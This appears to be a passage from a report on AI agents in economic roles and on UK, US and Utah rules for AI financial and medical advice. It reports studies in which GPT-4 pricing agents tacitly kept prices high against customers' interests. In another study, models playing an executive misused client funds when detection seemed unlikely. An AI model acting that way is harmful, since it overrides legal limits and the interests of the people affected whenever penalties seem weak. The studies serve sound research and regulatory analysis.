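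e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈))

For Claude, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and a higher price subtracts 1.623 for each unit of the logarithm of price. A price rise therefore cancels the advantage of the top row when

1.623 × ln(new price / old price) = 1.224

which gives a ratio of e^0.754, or about 2.1. By this estimate, a $20 lamp in the bottom row is as likely to be chosen as the same lamp at $42 in the top row. The next table applies this calculation to four features and shows, in per cent, how much more a seller could charge without losing sales.

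| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113 | 91 | 17 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92 | 65 | 138 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35 | 67 | 28 |
| Twice as many reviews | 19 | 37 | 17 |

A higher rating may be worth paying for, and the shop's endorsement could be informative, although here it was random. In these tests, a lamp's place in the top row gave the buyer no information about the lamp, so paying more for that place wasted money.

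These figures apply to choices between products that differ in many ways. When the products were identical except that one was priced slightly lower, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. Such errors still waste the user's money, but the result suggests that newer models rarely pay double for an identical product on the same page. The risk is greater when no product is clearly best and position on the page decides the choice.

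Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of product data made much difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position effect remained. A model update can also change how a user's agent chooses. Between its preview and its official release, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

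Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues kept one product and its price the same but had a second model rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The new description had no clear effect in three-quarters of cases, but some of the other effects were large. GPT-4.1, for example, chose one mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often after the rewrite. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying agent.

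People also favour products at the top of a page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared agents with human shoppers. Product order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, while ratings changed them by 5, price by 9.4 and nudges by 9.9. The largest effects on agents were more than 90 points. The study treats all of these as biases, but a strong response to order is more clearly a fault than a strong response to price or ratings, which may mean that the agent compares products more carefully than a person does.

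The problem persists in models newer than the ones in these studies. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) also converts sellers' marketing cues into price premiums, and it found a strong bias towards the options listed first. The agents responded to some cues and not others, in a pattern that did not simply match people's. A shop therefore can't assume that tricks that work on people will also work on agents, and a consumer who knows those tricks may not recognise what has influenced her agent.

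### Bargaining too generously

Some purchases involve negotiation, where an agent can lose its client's money by being too generous. Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a purely selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. People usually offer 40–50% and often reject low offers as unfair.

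BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, summarises experiments by Douglas Araujo and Harald Uhlig with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The models sometimes behaved selfishly, sometimes behaved like people, and sometimes gave away more than half. The same model could switch between these patterns. Models kept a larger share when the stakes were high and were usually more generous to humans than to other models.

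A player who cares about the other person can rationally be generous, but an agent negotiating for a client is giving away the client's money. If a supplier would accept $40 out of $100 and the agent offers $60, the client loses $20 unnecessarily. The brief reports that models often offered more than they needed to, especially to humans, and suggests that this is because they are trained to be helpful and polite. A client could reasonably want a fair deal with a long-term supplier, so she needs to tell the agent which kind of deal she wants.

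### Two models that keep prices high

Generosity disappears when two agents set prices for competing firms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

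The demand formula shows why high prices are tempting but hard to keep. Each unit costs 1 to make. With the main settings, the formula gives these profits per round:

| | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts B | 1.65 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 19.5 |

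When A and B both charge the monopoly price, A can gain about 7 by undercutting B for one round. If B retaliates and both drop to competitive prices, A earns about 11 less in every later round. An agent that expects retaliation should therefore keep its price high. At the monopoly price, customers pay about 31% more than they would under competition.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. The first set told the agent to avoid anything that undermined profitability. Although nothing in it would look like an order to fix prices, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The second set, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, led to lower prices than the first.

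The agents' plans suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The reasons an agent writes may not be what causes its choices, so Fish and colleagues went back to points early in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to cut their prices over several rounds after a competitor's cut, and to raise them after a competitor's rise. Economists have long described this pattern as a way for firms to sustain high prices without an agreement.

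The main data come from GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, but the latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. They also held when demand changed randomly and when different kinds of pricing agent competed. Better reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem, because good reasoning leads to the conclusion that a price war would hurt both firms. Each agent did what its own firm asked, and this harmed the customers, whom neither agent served.

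The experiment used a simulated market. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Their adoption makes the experiment relevant to real prices but doesn't show that these tools have raised them.

### Using customers' money

In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, published in November 2024, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues asked nine models to play the chief executive of a financial firm that could use its customers' assets to repay its debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' money. The researchers ran a basic version of the scenario, then varied the executive's attitude to risk, the potential profits and the regulation the firm faced.

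The models differed widely in how often they misused the money in the basic version of the scenario. Changes to the scenario shifted their choices in the directions economic theory predicts, though by different amounts. Higher expected profits made misuse more likely, while risk aversion and stricter regulation made it less likely.

An invented example shows what such a response implies. Suppose misusing the assets would gain the firm £20 million if nobody found out and cost it £30 million if the regulator did. If q is the chance of discovery, the expected gain in millions is

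20(1 − q) − 30q = 20 − 50q

A risk-neutral executive who counted only the firm's money would misuse the assets whenever q was below 40%. The expected gain is £5 million when q is 30%, and the expected loss is £5 million when q is 50%. These choices are consistent and would pass any test of whether the executive responds sensibly to incentives, but an honest executive would refuse at every value of q because the money belongs to someone else.

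The experiment therefore shows a danger that consistency tests can't detect. A model that takes the chance of being caught into account is treating a legal and moral limit as a risk to be weighed against the gain. It will behave well only while the incentives favour doing so, and a test under strict regulation wouldn't show what it would do under weak regulation.

If penalties deter a model, regulators have a way to influence it, which is better than a model that misuses the money whatever the penalty. The experiment used older models and had them play an executive under pressure, so their choices may reflect the character and not what an agent would do with real accounts. But a firm that gives an agent access to customers' money would want a model that refuses to misuse it both in role-play and with real accounts, and software that blocks the transfer if the model doesn't refuse.

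### A shop with real money

In all these experiments the contracts, shops and markets were simulated, so nobody lost any money. Vending-Bench, a simulation cited by Fish and colleagues, has an agent run a whole vending-machine business. It shows which models earn more, but unlike *EconEvals* it has no known best result, so it can't show how much profit an agent missed.

Anthropic has tested the same idea with real goods. In Project Vend, which it described in June 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose what to stock, set prices, dealt with customers by message and asked people to do the physical work.

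The shop lost money. After staff started asking for metal cubes as a joke, the agent sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sometimes gave items away. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The agent could have caught these errors by comparing what it paid with what it charged, without hidden information about demand.

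The discounts resemble the excessive generosity in the ultimatum game, though one shop is not enough evidence that the cause was the same. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the loss-making weeks had largely ended in a second phase of the project. Newer models and better tools contributed to the improvement.

These losses were documented in a real deployment, but they were small and Anthropic had agreed to bear them. The shop's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed seeing what they could get the agent to do. That made the shop harder to run than an ordinary office kiosk. But an agent that sells to the public will also deal with people who try to talk it into a discount, and some of them will be using their own agents.

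## Who answers for the advice under financial and medical rules

Anthropic had agreed to bear the losses of its office shop, but someone who loses money on a chatbot's advice has no such agreement with the developer. Their chance of recovering the money depends more on which company gave the advice and how the law classifies it than on how bad the advice was.

### Rules that attach to activities

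In the United Kingdom, a business needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to carry out certain activities, such as giving investment advice, "by way of business". *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) defines this phrase as continuously and for commercial purposes. The rules apply equally to a bank, a technology company or a dentist. The Treasury sets the limits of what the FCA regulates, known as the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

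The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* on 6 July 2026. Its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, how AI could change consumer finance by 2030.

British rules divide help with money into four kinds, which the Gibraltar law firm Hassans sets out in *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026). Protection and cost both rise from the first kind to the last.

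- Education explains how a product works.
- Guidance describes a person's options without telling her which to choose.
- Targeted support, introduced in April 2026, lets a firm suggest a ready-made option to people in similar circumstances.
- Advice is a personal recommendation, and it must meet the suitability standard.

A chatbot can influence an investment without giving regulated advice. Suppose a saver asks what to do with £10,000. The chatbot replies that people with decades until retirement often hold mostly shares, and that index funds tend to be cheap. She then buys an index fund through an investment app. The chatbot's answer would probably count as guidance because it named no product. The app's owner has FCA permission, but it only carried out her order.

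A chatbot that asks about a user's age, income and debts and then names a fund is a harder case. An adviser who did that would be giving regulated advice. But the FCA says it doesn't regulate general chatbots, because their developers haven't set them up to help with financial decisions. A tool built to give financial advice would probably need permission.

Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. It fits poorly with a system that regulates activities, since the chatbot in the example does much the same thing as the adviser. The developer could reply that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising anyone. That reply gets weaker if the developer starts earning referral fees or selling prominent placement to financial firms. Mills expects such arrangements to blur the boundary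 further.

Mills recommended that the FCA review people's use of general chatbots for money decisions within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027, but he did not propose extending the perimeter immediately. On 13 October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the perimeter might eventually have to move but that this was a question for society and Parliament, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Six days later, his colleague Jessica Rusu said the FCA's answer was to "make the existing boundary clearer", according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*.

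### What investors believe

Many people don't know where the regulatory boundary is. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% thought they could get compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to invest based on AI output alone.

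The 44% were partly right, because the rules do cover an AI tool that an authorised firm uses to give advice, but it is a mistake to assume the same of a general chatbot. The sample was small and limited to younger people interested in investing. However, Mills's survey of 5,026 UK adults found a similar gap, with only about two in five correctly identifying the protection they would have.

In the same survey, people seemed to turn to AI most for difficult decisions. Among those who had sought debt advice in the past year, 45% had used AI to help, compared with 8% of those who had shopped for home insurance. However, only 2% of the sample had sought debt advice, so the 45% figure is based on about 100 people.

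In the FCA's survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Checking sources is useful, but it mainly catches false facts. An investor could check every source and still not discover that her portfolio depended almost entirely on one answer about risk.

### The same bad recommendation from three sources

The 58-year-old in the earlier example had £40,000 and a £30,000 loan due in two years. She followed a recommendation to put 90% of her money into shares and lost £14,400 when they fell by 40%.

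If a human adviser at an authorised firm recommended the portfolio, the client first complains to the firm, which should have a record of what she said and the reasons for the recommendation. If the firm rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the firm to pay. If the firm has gone out of business, she can apply to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

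Compensation normally aims to put the client where suitable advice would have left her, so she might not get the whole £14,400. Suppose suitable advice would have been to keep £30,000 in cash for the loan and put £10,000 into shares. She would then have lost £4,000, so her claim is for about £10,400. With that money she could repay the loan, which she can't do with the £25,600 she has left.

The table compares her position if the same recommendation comes from a chatbot.

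| | Human adviser at an authorised firm | Advice chatbot run by an authorised firm | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the recommendation suit her? | Yes | Yes | Not under FCA rules |
| Who answers to the FCA for it? | The firm | The firm, even if another company supplied the model | Nobody |
| Can she go to the ombudsman? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a compensation scheme if the firm fails? | Yes, up to a limit | Yes, up to a limit | No |

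The last column follows the FCA's current view of general chatbots. The two chatbots could run on the same model and produce the same words.

If she had used the general chatbot, she could still sue the developer. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss. The developer would probably point to terms that tell users to make their own decisions. Consumer law might help, but Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that its effectiveness against AI-related harm can depend on context. Few people would risk a contested case against a large technology company for £10,400.

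### When the chatbot acts

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when an agent also moves the money. Suppose a saver tells an agent to keep her cash in the best-paying account, and it moves £20,000 into one she can't withdraw from for a year. She then needs the money before the year is up. Her bank followed a valid instruction, and the new bank described its account correctly. The developer can say she gave the agent permission and never mentioned needing quick access.

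Mills notes that payment rules are still written as if a person approves each payment. He recommends that the FCA help build a common system showing whom an agent acts for, what that person has allowed it to do and how they can withdraw permission. Such records would show whether the agent exceeded its instructions. The agent in this example stayed within them, so someone would still have to decide who bears the loss when an agent makes a poor choice within its limits.

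The FCA took a firmer line in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company whose agent provides regulated services, and the FCA will use its powers against companies that provide them without permission. Payments, credit broking and financial advice are among the activities that may need permission, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The statement, which named no company, came out on the day Meta launched Muse in the UK, an agent that Meta says can renew car insurance and chase refunds, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*.

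Authorised firms remain responsible for any agents they use, including those bought from outside suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the FCA wants firms to demonstrate that they understand the systems they use. On 30 November the FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice, stressing that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered an official survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

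### Brokers and advisers in the United States

American law places different duties on brokers and investment advisers. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when recommending an investment. An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty under a 1940 law and must put the client's interests first for as long as the relationship lasts.

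Suppose a broker and an adviser each use a model to draft the 58-year-old's portfolio. Both must have good reason to think it is right for her, and it isn't enough that a model produced it. If rising share prices later make the portfolio riskier while she still holds it, the adviser will usually have a duty to notice, but the broker will have that duty only if he agreed to monitor the account.

FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it also covers AI agents and asks firms to consider where a person should review the agents' actions and how to record them. Customers usually take complaints against brokers to arbitration, since the United States has no counterpart to Britain's ombudsman.

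General chatbots raise a question of definition in America similar to the one in Britain. American law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It is unclear whether a monthly subscription to a chatbot that answers questions on every subject counts as compensation for advice.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that came closer to testing how such systems choose. It would have required firms to look for conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise them. A brokerage, for example, would have had to check whether its model favoured products that earned the brokerage more. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but the older duties still forbid firms to put their own interests first.

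### When medical software is a device

In medicine, the American rules depend on what software is for and who uses it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, provided it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
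- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations directly to patients fails the third condition. A model that lists possible causes of a patient's symptoms for her doctor may therefore be exempt, while the same model could count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose her at home. This helps explain why OpenAI says its health service is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement matters but isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider how a company designs and promotes its product.

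The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition depends on doctors catching mistakes, but doctors in Qazi's trial often missed planted errors despite their training on AI. A doctor may also find a model's explanation convincing even though it leaves out what determined the answer.

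If a product counts as a device, its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective. For a diagnostic tool, the evidence usually includes the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. Together, these figures show more clearly than a single accuracy score how the tool trades missed diseases against false alarms.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

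Utah is testing an AI system that takes over part of a doctor's job by handling requests to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company during a trial, and in January 2026 it did so for Doctronic, the health technology company behind the system. The agreement runs for 12 months and includes the state's professional licensing division as a party (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Such agreements can include compensation for users and fines, according to the National Law Review.

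The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes three phases, and in the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. The pilot was still in this phase after about three months, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription on its own.

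By then the office knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and its doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

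Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). For prescription renewals, a system could match doctors that often and still have a serious fault. If doctors would refuse 10 of every 1,000 requests, a system that approved all 1,000 would agree with them 99% of the time but miss every patient who should have been refused. A tester would need to know how the system handles those 10 requests.

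On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its letter, and the state replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

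The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the disputed question of whether to require access to a patient's health record from her usual clinic before the system renews a drug. The record might show that her kidneys have got worse since her last visit, even if she doesn't think to mention it. But the requirement could shut out patients whose clinic doesn't share records, and some of them might run out of medicine. The memorandum therefore compares the system with ordinary renewals, in which doctors don't always have the full record either.

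Seven months into the pilot, the list had 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Faster renewals can prevent only those that result from lapsed prescriptions.

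### Whether the rules test how a system decides

The rules described here mostly concern whether advice was right for the person who received it, whether a company was honest about its product and whether someone supervised it. None specifically requires a company to show that its system gives the same answer when only the wording changes, or a different answer when an important fact changes.

Britain's rules for authorised firms would be the easiest to adapt to do this. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm. A firm that compared outcomes across groups might notice that its model gave bad advice to freelancers, though perhaps only after they had lost money. To find the fault earlier, it could give the model the 58-year-old's details twice, first with the loan due in two years and then in 15. If the recommended portfolio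 stayed the same, the firm would have reason to doubt that the advice took account of her capacity for risk. The FCA could ask to see such results when a firm claims to understand its system.

Utah could do something similar before it lets the AI renew prescriptions alone. Testers could submit requests for pairs of invented patients who differ only in one fact that should stop a renewal, such as a pregnancy or a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed. They would learn little about whether the AI catches such facts from how often it agrees with doctors on ordinary requests.

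### Protection or access

The first argument for tighter rules is that people already use chatbots as advisers and often think they have protection. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first received wrong information from a general AI tool and were then hard to persuade to take a safer course. Developers are also better placed than users to find faults, and could spread the cost of compensation over millions of customers. Authorised firms also call the rules unfair, because they stop firms from giving the kind of personal help that unregulated chatbots give freely.

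Hassans replies that bringing every general model inside the regulatory perimeter would be unworkable and would probably lead the models to refuse questions about money. Only 9% of UK adults get traditional financial advice in a year, so most people whose questions were refused would not go to an adviser instead. If Choukmane and colleagues' simulation is a fair guide, many of them would save less and hold too little in shares. The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar argument for automatic renewals in mental health, saying that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate care.

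This argument is weaker where free human help exists, as it does for debt in Britain. People with serious debts would lose little if a chatbot sent them to a charity. The people with the most to gain from a chatbot also may not use it. In Mills's survey, 24% of adults said that nothing would encourage them to use AI to manage their money, and they tended to be older and on lower incomes.

The Treasury can already take a middle course between full regulation and none, by placing rules on a specific activity without making every company that carries it out seek full authorisation. Under such rules, the developer of a general chatbot might have to tell users plainly that they have no right to compensation, report serious errors and publish the results of tests with paired clients. Stricter duties could apply once the chatbot named products, earned commission or moved money. Which? supports supervised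 trials of new AI services, provided the trials are also used to look rigorously for gaps in the rules.

The lighter duties would not enable the 58-year-old to recover her £10,400 from the provider of a general chatbot. But if a published test had shown that a loan's due date made no difference to the recommended portfolio, she or the FCA could have seen the problem before she invested.
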